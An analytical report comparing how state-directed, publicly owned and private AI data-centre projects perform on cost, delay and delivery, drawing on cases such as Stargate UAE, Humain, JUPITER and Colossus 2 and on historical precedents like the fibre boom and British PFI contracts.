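The first two statements come from The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) and *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), and the third from TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The last comes from Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, which reported on 8 December that crews were also preparing for the next phase.

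Nothing had been shown to be running by then, so operational capacity was zero. At Abilene, the first building was fully operational about three months after the first racks arrived. A similar interval would put Stargate UAE's first computing in early 2027, a few months later than the date given a year earlier. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also close to finishing a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman.

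### What the war changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

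The UAE then began to redesign the campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The original plan put all 5 GW on ten square miles. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the project would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and facilities inside mountains for military data. The first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

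The war's effect on the first 200 MW is hard to isolate. The promised date slipped after the fighting started, but many private American sites have slipped at least as much without a war. The war will probably affect the remaining 4 GW more. Spreading that capacity across several sites limits the damage from any one strike, but each site then needs its own substation, cooling and defences. Abundant energy was a reason to put everything in one place, although Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full project could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

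### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain is more directly state-owned. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI. Its American partners include Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Amazon and Elon Musk's AI company. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, the same limit as G42.

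Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2025 that its first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in early 2026 with up to 100 MW each. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), Humain is moving ahead with plans for more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule despite the war. That schedule claim is difficult to check because it is unclear how much capacity Humain has running.

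Humain's funding is also far from complete. People familiar with the plan told Al-Eqtisadiah in September that the company wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per GW of IT power, 6 GW would cost about $230 billion, so the first round would cover around 1%. The sovereign fund could pay far more, and customers may bring their own chips, as some of Oracle's do, but Humain's 6 GW still looks more like an ambition than a construction plan.

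### Did state direction make the difference?

Governments started these projects, and in the UAE only governments could have, because the chips came through a deal between states. Beijing's plan decided where many data centres went and helped Huawei find buyers, but it also encouraged local officials to build sites that nobody needed. Private developers can overbuild too, but their investors and lenders bear most of the loss, while in China local governments bear some of it.

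State direction has not yet produced large sites faster than private investment has. Horinger took 20 months to open its first building and another 14 to reach 170 MW. New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months to start computing and then grew several times larger, and Colossus 2 was even faster.

Horinger's pace is a poor measure of how quickly Chinese crews can build, because Huawei may have opened its buildings only as fast as it had chips to fill them. Nobody knows what the same officials and builders would have achieved with unlimited Nvidia chips. Cheap energy, on the other hand, could make state direction look more effective than it is. Inner Mongolia's wind, sun and land would attract developers under almost any system, and private companies such as DeepSeek have chosen the region too.

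The evidence is also weaker for China and the Gulf than for the United States. Permit files and company reports showed that Stargate's New Mexico campus might be years late, but comparable delays in Inner Mongolia or Abu Dhabi may never become public unless a satellite image shows them. Even at Horinger, where the satellite images are good, the share of racks in use comes from a local report, and including that figure changes the estimate by about a quarter.

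## What does the record of railways, broadband and public-private contracts show?

Most AI data-centre projects are less than three years old, so it is not yet clear who loses money when demand falls or a contract lasts longer than the need for it. Railways, power lines, hospitals and fibre-optic networks have much longer records. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected the largest dataset on what such projects cost.

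### Which projects go over budget

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final costs of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimates at the final decision to build. It adjusts for inflation and uses only written records, such as accounts and audits. The projects belong to governments and businesses and cover 23 types, 12 of which are in the table.

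| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
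| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The researchers explain the ranking by how much a project repeats one basic unit. Crews building a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times, so they get better at it and a mistake stays small, whereas an Olympic Games is a one-off. The researchers call the first four types in the table "modular natives" and found an average overrun of 12% for them, against 54% for everything else.

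Modular and other projects differ even more in their extreme overruns. On the fitted curves, modular projects that cost at least four times their estimate are about a sixth as common as those that cost at least double. Among other projects, they are about half as common. When extreme overruns are that frequent, the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next budget, because one extreme overrun can outweigh dozens of ordinary results.

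The test is weaker than it looks because there is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is. The researchers put the four project types with the smallest overruns in the modular group, so that group was bound to have a lower average overrun than the rest. Roads, at 15%, count as non-modular, while pipelines, at 14%, count as modular and make up most of that group. IT projects make up about half of the comparison group. Without them, its average overrun falls to about 33%, which is still nearly three times the modular figure.

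### Does ownership matter?

*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004), a study of 258 projects, is one of the few to compare owners. Four privately owned bridges and tunnels went over budget by an average of 34%, and eight owned by ordinary public bodies by an average of 23%. With so few projects, that difference could easily be chance. The privately financed Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more than planned.

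Three bridges and tunnels owned by state companies had far larger overruns, at 110%. High-speed railways also had larger overruns under state companies (88%) than under other public owners (15%), though three Japanese lines strongly influenced the result. The researchers suggest that state companies escape both the scrutiny ministries face and the competition private firms face. If they are right, the risk applies more to Saudi Arabia's Humain and China's state telecom companies than to a public laboratory such as Jülich. But state companies did better than other public owners in urban rail, so the pattern is far from certain.

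Project duration had a clearer effect. Each year between the decision to build and the opening added about 4.6 percentage points to the cost overrun, although duration explained only about 12% of the variation. After accounting for duration, it made no detectable difference whether the project was a road, a railway or a bridge. Repeated designs may therefore save money partly because they finish sooner.

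Project types differ much more in the 2026 data than private and ordinary public owners do in the 2004 data, so project type may well explain more than ownership. But neither study tests the two together, and the 2004 sample contains no private roads or railways.

### Where data centres fit

The 2026 sample contains no data centres, but Flyvbjerg and his co-authors name them as a modular type worth adding. Much of a campus is repeated. Abilene has eight similar buildings, Amazon uses a standard design, and a cluster consists of thousands of identical racks. But a campus is also a construction project, an IT project and sometimes a power station project. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found IT riskier than the other 22 project types, mainly because of its extreme cases. Installing standard racks is probably safer than writing a new software system for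 a government department, the kind of IT project that tends to fail.

Overruns should mostly affect the construction budget, because the chips are bought as finished products. Epoch AI puts the cost of 1 GW of IT power at $38 billion, of which construction is $12 billion. A construction overrun of 58%, the average for buildings, would raise the cost of the whole site by 18%, and one of 12%, the average for modular projects, would raise it by 4%.

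Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to something between the two. nPlan, which sells forecasts of construction schedules, claims in *The Data Center Delivery Problem* that a $1 billion data centre routinely costs $1.3 billion and that 88% of projects are delayed before the foundations are in. nPlan has an interest in alarming figures, but a 30% overrun would put data centres near bridges and mines in Flyvbjerg's ranking.

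The announced cost of the campus at Saline Township, Michigan, rose from $7 billion in 2025 to $16 billion in April 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz, and the developer did not explain the difference. This 129% increase isn't necessarily an overrun, because the first figure came with the announcement and the second with the financing, and the plans may have grown in between. Under Flyvbjerg's method, the $16 billion would probably count as the estimate.

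Data centre design is also changing. Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*, a release from a construction consultancy, describes 2025 as the year developers began moving from air-cooled buildings to denser, liquid-cooled ones. A builder can repeat a design across one campus, but may have to change it for the next.

### The American fibre boom

American telecoms companies rapidly laid long-distance fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, almost entirely with private money. Internet traffic was growing about 100% a year, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article in the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine, but industry officials claimed it was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 16-fold a year. The economist Shane Greenstein told the magazine that several firms had invested heavily "in an uncoordinated way", each expecting huge demand.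 In Washington, D.C., so many companies were digging up the streets that the mayor ordered a moratorium on trenching.

| Year | Yearly price of a high-speed link, Los Angeles to New York |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $1,800,000 |
| 2001 | $590,000 |
| 2002 | $194,000 |

The price fell 89% in two years. Carriers such as Global Crossing and Williams Communications filed for bankruptcy. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's debt at $650 billion and compared the crash with the American railway booms that ended in the depressions of 1873 and 1893.

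The cable stayed in the ground, and Gerena quotes a researcher who said companies could buy failed carriers' assets for a cent on the dollar. US LEC, a North Carolina carrier, expanded across 11 states by leasing cheap capacity. Investors had in effect paid for a network that other companies and their customers then used at a fraction of its cost.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, found that the physical building of networks did not look excessive once he counted only the miles each company owned. Carriers often swapped or leased strands in each other's cables and counted the same route as their own. The collapse in prices is consistent with his finding, because better equipment was also multiplying the traffic that each strand could carry. Announced data-centre capacity can be double-counted in a similar way, as when two companies' plans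 covered the same land at Abilene.

The private boom also left gaps in coverage because companies built between large cities and in dense business districts, where they expected the most customers. One consultant told Gerena that 96% of rural areas had no affordable high-speed access, and that access there could cost 10 to 20 times the urban price.

### The federal broadband programme

Congress set aside $42.5 billion in November 2021 to connect homes and businesses with poor internet service. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) gives the money to states, which choose companies to build the networks. Federal officials needed better maps of who lacked service before they could divide the money among the states, which they did in June 2023. Two years later a new administration dropped the preference for fibre and made the states take new bids.

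The Commerce Department approved the last of the 56 state and territory plans in August 2026, four years and nine months after the law passed. By comparison, the fibre boom went from start to collapse in about three years. The plans cover 3.79 million locations and $18.19 billion of construction, or about $4,800 per location (Neenan 2026, *With all BEAD Plans Approved*). About 63% of the locations will get fibre and 22% will get satellite service. Michigan, Hawaii, Virginia and California were among the states that had started building by early September (Clark 2026, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*).

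The approved projects use only 43% of the original sum, so the programme is both slower and cheaper than Congress planned. It will also leave some places without good service. The policy specialist Carol Mattey thought another round of funding could begin in about nine months (Keith, 2026, *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill*).

Comparing the two on speed alone would be unfair, because the programme serves places that private companies had passed over for 20 years, where each connection costs more and brings in less. But nearly all of the delay came before construction, in mapping, planning, bidding and rebidding, so difficult terrain doesn't explain it. The public supercomputers in Edinburgh and at the EU's AI Factories were delayed in the same way.

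### British private finance contracts

From 1992, Britain paid for many schools, hospitals and roads through the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) and a later version, PF2. A private company borrowed the money and built the asset, and the government then paid it a yearly charge for 25 to 30 years. The charge covered debt, maintenance and sometimes services such as cleaning. Britain had more than 700 of these contracts by 2018, when the government stopped signing new ones.

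The National Audit Office scrutinises public spending for Parliament. Its report *PFI* (2003) found that 24% of Private Finance Initiative (PFI) projects were late and 22% cost the public more than agreed, compared with 70% and 73% of government projects in a 1999 survey. Later figures are less favourable to PFI.

| Projects finished 2003–2008 | On time | At the agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | 69% | 65% |
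| Other public projects | 63% | 54% |

These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Performance of PFI Construction* (2009), which warned against comparing PFI and non-PFI projects directly. Project managers reported on their own work, and the two groups contained different kinds of building. The likely range for the share of PFI projects finished on time, 60% to 78%, also includes the figure for non-PFI projects.

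Among PFI projects, about 84% of schools opened on time but only 53% of hospitals. Schools are simpler to build, and they had to be ready for pupils in September. The 31-point gap is five times the gap between PFI and ordinary contracts, so in this survey the kind of building seems to have mattered more than who financed it.

The contracts gave companies a strong reason to finish, because the government paid nothing until the building was ready. But "on time" was measured only from the signing of the contract, so it left out the bidding, which could take so long that the Treasury capped it at 18 months.

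Private finance also cost more than government borrowing, by 2 to 3.75 percentage points according to the National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018). Raising the interest rate on a 30-year, £100 million loan from 2% to 4% increases total interest from £34 million to £73 million. One group of schools cost about 40% more than it would have with government borrowing, and a parliamentary committee estimated that a hospital cost 70% more.

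Supporters argued that better construction and maintenance would make up for this. The Department for Education found that private finance had little or no effect on what its schools cost to build, and the Treasury never collected the data needed to judge whether the other benefits were worth the price. Departments still had a reason to use PFI, because most of the debt did not count in the main measure of government borrowing. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) cites OECD research finding that such projects usually finish on time and on budget but are no better in quality.

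Long contracts also make it expensive to change plans. Liverpool City Council was paying about £4 million a year for Parklands High School, which stood empty. It expected to pay another £47 million by 2028 for a school that had cost about £24 million to build.

### Public building that reached everyone

In 1935 about one in ten American farms had electricity, compared with about nine in ten homes in towns. Private utilities thought farms were too far apart for a line to recover its cost. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration that year, and in 1936 Congress authorised $410 million of loans over ten years, nearly $10 billion in today's money.

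Most of the loans went to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. Households signed up before the line reached them, so the lender knew there would be customers. Engineers simplified and standardised the poles and wires, which cut the cost of a mile of line from roughly $1,500 to under $1,000. About nine in ten farms had power by the early 1950s. The programme was not especially quick, but it reached customers that private companies had refused, and the government got most of its money back.

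China built its high-speed railways quickly. The first 350 km/h line opened in 2008, and the network passed 50,000 km at the end of 2025. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that the lines cost $17 million to $21 million a kilometre, about two-thirds of the cost in other countries, partly because the state railway reused standard designs for track, bridges and stations. At those prices the network would have cost around $1 trillion, about what Fitzgerald expects four American companies to spend on capital projects in 2027.

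China's state railway company now owes about 6 trillion yuan (roughly $850 billion), and many lines in poorer regions carry too few passengers to cover their costs. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute China's success in building to its use of modules. But only 141 of the projects in their sample are Chinese, and they acknowledge that reliable Chinese data are hard to get.

### What carries over to data centres

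| Case | Who bore the losses | Who committed to use it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fibre | Shareholders and lenders | Few customers in advance | Investors, by withholding money |
| US broadband programme | Taxpayers, up to the grant | Nobody; households choose | Each new administration |
| British private finance | The company until opening, then mostly taxpayers | Government, for 25 to 30 years | Government, at high cost |
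| Rural electrification | Cooperatives, then the federal lender | Farmers who joined | Congress |
| China's high-speed rail | The state railway | The state | Central government |

Paying only when a building opens should work for data centres too, and the EU has copied this approach for its gigafactories. It protects the buyer's money but does not make up for delays, which do more harm when the asset ages quickly. A hospital that opens a year late still has nearly all of its useful life ahead, while chips that sat installed through a year's delay would have used up about a sixth of theirs.

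The rapid ageing of chips also makes the fibre boom a less reassuring precedent. A company that bought cable cheaply in 2002 could wait years for traffic to grow. If AI demand slumped for three years, idle chips would lose half their value, or $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) also notes that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than its financing. Only the building and the grid connection, about a third of the cost, resemble fibre in this respect. Buyers who could use cheap chips immediately would still benefit, but only for a few years.

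Unlike the fibre boom, today's build-out has firm commitments from customers, though most come from a few AI companies. The British contracts show that a commitment can also be too long. A government that bought computing for 25 years could end up paying for capacity it no longer uses, as happened with the empty Liverpool school. The EU plans five-year purchases, which roughly match the life of the chips but leave the owner to find later customers for a building that will last decades.

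Stopping or rewriting a project is more disruptive in computing than in most public works. After the US federal government changed its broadband rules in 2025, states could still order much the same cable a year later. A government that restarts a computing tender after a year has to consider new chips and perhaps a different building to hold them.

Building the same design repeatedly is the lesson that applies best to data centres, because it does not depend on who owns the site. Public buyers have rarely been able to do this, since a laboratory orders one machine every several years and starts a new design each time. The seven EU gigafactories will come from up to seven consortia, each with its own design. Rural electrification suggests an alternative, in which a public lender supplies one standard design and many local owners build it. That would suit the shell, the substation and the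 cooling, provided the standard allowed for future rack designs.

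## How do the public and private records compare once measured the same way?

Railways and hospitals have decades of records on cost and delay, but the longest comparable record for AI computers covers about six years. Epoch AI calculated from it that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by 1.8. These figures measure who owns the chips, so they are little evidence of how well each sector carries out its projects.

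### The dataset behind the 80%

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from public sources. They ran Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract machine names, checked the results by hand, and added entries from the TOP500 and other lists. A machine qualified if it had AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the computing performance of the largest machine at the time. After removing duplicates, doubtful entries and planned machines, they analysed the remaining 470.

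Epoch AI classes a machine as private if a company owns it and public if a government or university does. It classes a machine as mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if it is a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. This threshold produces some odd results. Abilene is listed as private, despite its tax abatements, and Stargate UAE as mixed. An EU gigafactory of 150 MW, with public purchases worth about 23% of its cost, would count as private even if governments were its largest customer.

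Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset holds only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, under 5% of Google's Nvidia chips and none of Apple's. Governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset overstates the public share.

Public machines made up 9% of the capacity in the dataset in May 2025, with a 90% interval of 5% to 16%. That share is about right if the dataset missed public and private machines equally often. The bias is largest if the dataset included every public machine and missed only private ones, in which case the true public share was between 1% and 2%.

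The lower figures are more plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. A 9% public share would be 1.4 million, far more than governments own and equal to about 33 machines the size of El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer in the dataset.

No newer figures divide the world's computing into public and private. Epoch AI's later work tracks chip sales instead of individual machines, which closes much of the coverage gap, but it has no public-sector category. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five largest hyperscalers' share of AI computing at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates there that projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though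 companies appear to own most of those chips. Governments may therefore have influenced much more of the build-out than they own.

### Do the shares and growth rates agree?

If companies owned 40% of capacity in 2019, they had about two-thirds as much as everyone else combined. At 80%, they had four times as much. That ratio rose sixfold in six years, or about 1.35 times a year. But if private capacity grew 2.7 times a year and public capacity 1.8 times, the ratio of private to public capacity would have grown 1.5 times a year, or more than 11-fold over the same period.

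The mixed group accounts for the difference. In May 2025 companies owned 80%, the public sector 9%, and the mixed group 11%. The company share was therefore almost nine times the public share, up from two-thirds of it in 2019, when the public share was about 60%. That ratio rose 13-fold in a little over six years, or by a factor of 1.5 a year.

The data do not justify so close a match. Pilz and colleagues put the public share at about 15% in early 2025, which would imply a yearly rate of 1.4. Epoch AI does not explain the drop from 15% to 9%, although both figures fall within its interval.

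The paper also gives growth rates of 2.7 and 1.9 for the largest machines in each sector, which are easy to confuse with the rates of 2.7 and 1.8 for each sector's total.

### Why the largest private machines grew faster

The table shows the paper's breakdown of yearly growth in the largest machines since mid-2021, using 8-bit performance, the basis of the H100-equivalent.

| Yearly growth of the largest machines | Private | Public |
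|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 3.17 times | 1.79 times |
| Number of chips | 2.14 times | 1.20 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.48 times | 1.48 times |
| Hardware cost | 2.39 times | 1.34 times |

Public buyers' chips improved as quickly as companies' chips did. The whole difference comes from the number of chips, which grew slowly in the public sector. The 90% interval for its growth factor (0.96 to 1.49) includes 1, which would mean no growth. The gap therefore reflects budgets more than slow procurement. Slow tenders would leave public machines behind, but the gap wouldn't widen each year unless tenders kept getting slower.

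Pilz and colleagues explain the gap in much the same way. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus had an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Governments usually build a few machines for research, while the big technology companies build dozens because they also serve millions of users. The paper does not test how much each reason contributes.

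It is harder to say which sector gets more computing for its money. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's performance for about 9% of its hardware cost, or 2.6 times as much computing per dollar. But the dataset's reported costs are mostly for public machines, while most private costs are modelled from chip prices. The paper expects its estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost nine times out of ten, so El Capitan's advantage could come from an error in Colossus's estimated cost. National laboratories may also pay less for chips. The paper cites an estimate that industrial buyers have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much.

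### The cases side by side

The next table compares 12 projects. Power means IT power, except for the UAE project, whose developers do not specify which kind they mean. Running capacity for the large American sites comes from Epoch AI, and planned capacity for most of them comes from its ranking of data centres by power. The table gives costs only where someone has published a total, converted at $1.16 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound. It omits Epoch AI's costs for private sites, which are no use for this comparison because they assume the same cost per watt at every site.

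| Project | Arrangement | Planned MW | Running MW | Months from decision to first use | Months from start of work, or contract, to first use | Cost per MW | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Privately led or assisted | 1,531 | 1,246 | Missing | 8 | Missing | Anthropic now rents part of it |
| New Carlisle | Privately led or assisted | 1,925 | 1,037 | Missing | 16 | Missing | None known |
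| Stargate Abilene | Publicly assisted | 824 | 824 | Missing | 16 | $57m | OpenAI dropped the expansion |
| Stargate New Mexico | Privately led or assisted | 1,750 | 0 | Missing | Not open after about 12 | Missing | Oracle replaced gas plants with fuel cells |
| Loughton, Essex | Privately led or assisted | 32 | 0 | Missing | Missing | $81m | Microsoft left |
| IndiaAI Mission | Publicly contracted | Missing | Missing | 10 | Missing | Missing | Suppliers offered 38,000 chips, against a target of 10,000 |
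| EU gigafactories | Publicly contracted | 930 | 0 | Not open after 22 | No contract yet | Missing | More sites, later deadlines |
| JUPITER | Publicly owned | 17 | 17 | 35 | 19 | $34m | Opened without one section |
| Isambard-AI | Publicly owned | 5 | 5 | 15 or fewer | 15 or fewer | $59m | Full opening about a year late |
| Edinburgh | Publicly owned | 24 | 0 | At least 51, expected | About 12, expected | $41m | Cancelled, then revived |
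| Horinger | State-directed | 351 | 170 | Missing | 20 | Missing | None known |
| Stargate UAE | State-directed | 1,000 | 0 | Not open after 19 | Missing | Missing | Later phases under redesign |

The decision date is missing for every private site because companies, unlike governments, seldom announce when they decide to build. Epoch AI instead counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so a private site's 16 months leaves out the search for land, power and money, while JUPITER's 35 months includes the choice of supplier.

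JUPITER took 19 months from contract to first use, not much longer than Abilene or New Carlisle took from the start of work. But New Carlisle opened with 398 MW, more than 20 times JUPITER's power. Abilene would be slower than JUPITER if counted from 2021, when the city annexed the land, but nobody had decided to build for OpenAI by then, and no public record gives the right starting date.

The definition of completion also varies. In 2025 AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* reported that Crusoe expected to complete the first two Abilene buildings in the first half of that year. Racks reached the first building in June and its chips were fully running in September, so the building was roughly on time if "complete" meant ready for racks, but about three months late if it meant ready for OpenAI.

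The cost column is the least reliable. Published totals range from $34 million to $81 million per MW, and the public and private ranges overlap. Pilz and colleagues warn that contract prices sometimes include years of running costs. Abilene's figure comes from a local agency that did not explain what the total covered.

About half the planned power is running at both the private projects (51%) and the publicly owned projects (48%) in the table. The two figures are close partly because of which projects the table includes. Stargate's other five American sites have roughly 4.4 GW of IT power planned and none running, and adding them would cut the private figure to 30%.

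### The private plans that disappear

A government that cancels a project usually has to announce it, and journalists and auditors ask where the money went, whereas a private plan can disappear from the news without an announcement. In 2022 the British chip company Graphcore announced a machine with 8,192 of its own processors. It is still on Epoch AI's list as planned but unlikely, with a note that there has been no news since then. Epoch AI's newer data-centre database includes planned sites only once construction has begun, so the machine would never have been listed there.

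SynMax, which sells construction data, counted nearly 600 projects in *Data Center Construction Trends* that developers had once scheduled to open in 2026, totalling more than 30 GW. It now expects about 200 of them, totalling around 10 GW, to open that year.

The EU's 19 AI Factories had the same deadline, and two or three of them (11% to 16%) will probably meet it. Private developers did better, at about a third, but much less well than the five largest campuses suggest. That figure may understate the private record, since the EU had chosen its sites and committed money to them, while many of SynMax's 600 were little more than announcements. Goldman Sachs's finding that 72% of data centres due within a year open on time is probably the fairer comparison, though the EU's programme looks worse against either figure.

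A fairer way to judge private plans is to use a list made before anyone knew the results. Epoch AI's mid-2025 clusters dataset lists planned machines with their expected sizes and dates. The table shows six of the largest due in 2026.

| Planned in mid-2025, due in 2026 | Expected H100-equivalents | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, full plan | 1,800,000 | Missed; only the first building is open |
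| Colossus 2 | 1,400,000 | Reached; 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, second phase | 760,000 | Reached; 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 680,000 | Reached; 769,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | 380,000 | Reached, judging by its power |
| Nebius, New Jersey | 380,000 | Unknown; well behind schedule in late 2025 |

Four of the six projects reached the expected size, a good record at this scale. But Epoch AI had rated all six as likely and had estimated some of the sizes from power figures, so the comparison partly tests Epoch AI's judgement.

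All six are private. The largest projects on the list with government involvement are due later. Fluidstack's 1 GW campus in France is due in 2028, the second phase of Stargate UAE in 2029 and the second phase of Humain's first big project in 2030, so nobody can run the same test on them until the end of the decade.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to compare public and private AI computers while adjusting for the differences between them. Pilz and colleagues come closest. They found that the gap in growth between the largest private and public machines was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but they did not adjust for budget, country or purpose. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists scientific supercomputers, company clusters and cloud regions in separate columns for each country. It does not treat commercial cloud regions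 as equivalent to scientific machines, but it offers no adjusted comparison either. Flyvbjerg's study of transport projects did compare owners, but it included only four private bridges and tunnels.

The measured gap between public and private systems can depend on the unit used. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Fugaku, a Japanese public supercomputer. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast on LINPACK, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500, but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no chips designed for AI. Eagle's advantage would therefore be much larger for training a chatbot than for modelling the climate.

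Country matters as much, because the large private sites in the table are all American and the publicly owned machines are all European or British. In Britain the usual ranking is reversed. Isambard-AI, a public machine, was fully open 22 months after the decision to build it, while grid officials told Nscale to expect no power at its private Loughton site until the 2030s. But Loughton needed at least six times as much power, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership either.

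OpenAI's projects allow a rough comparison with the same customer. Abilene began computing 16 months after work started. OpenAI left Stargate UK without buying any computing, and Stargate UAE has not opened 19 months after its announcement. The sites differed in the role of government, but also in local power, electricity prices, chip licences and exposure to war, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

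A proper study would begin with every project announced in a given year, including those later dropped. It would time each one from the day its backers committed money to the day its chips ran, and compare projects of similar size in the same country. It would count tax breaks, cheap land and guarantees as public spending. It would also need a measure of success that suits each owner. This might be revenue for Colossus 2 and, for JUPITER, the share of computing time that went to research no company would have funded, since most of its users could not pay.

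Epoch AI's dataset already contains most of the data needed for the list of projects, including the sector, planned size and planned date of hundreds of machines. The list still needs the dates on which companies decided to build and the value of the public help each site received. Governments could provide that value by publishing what they gave each project.
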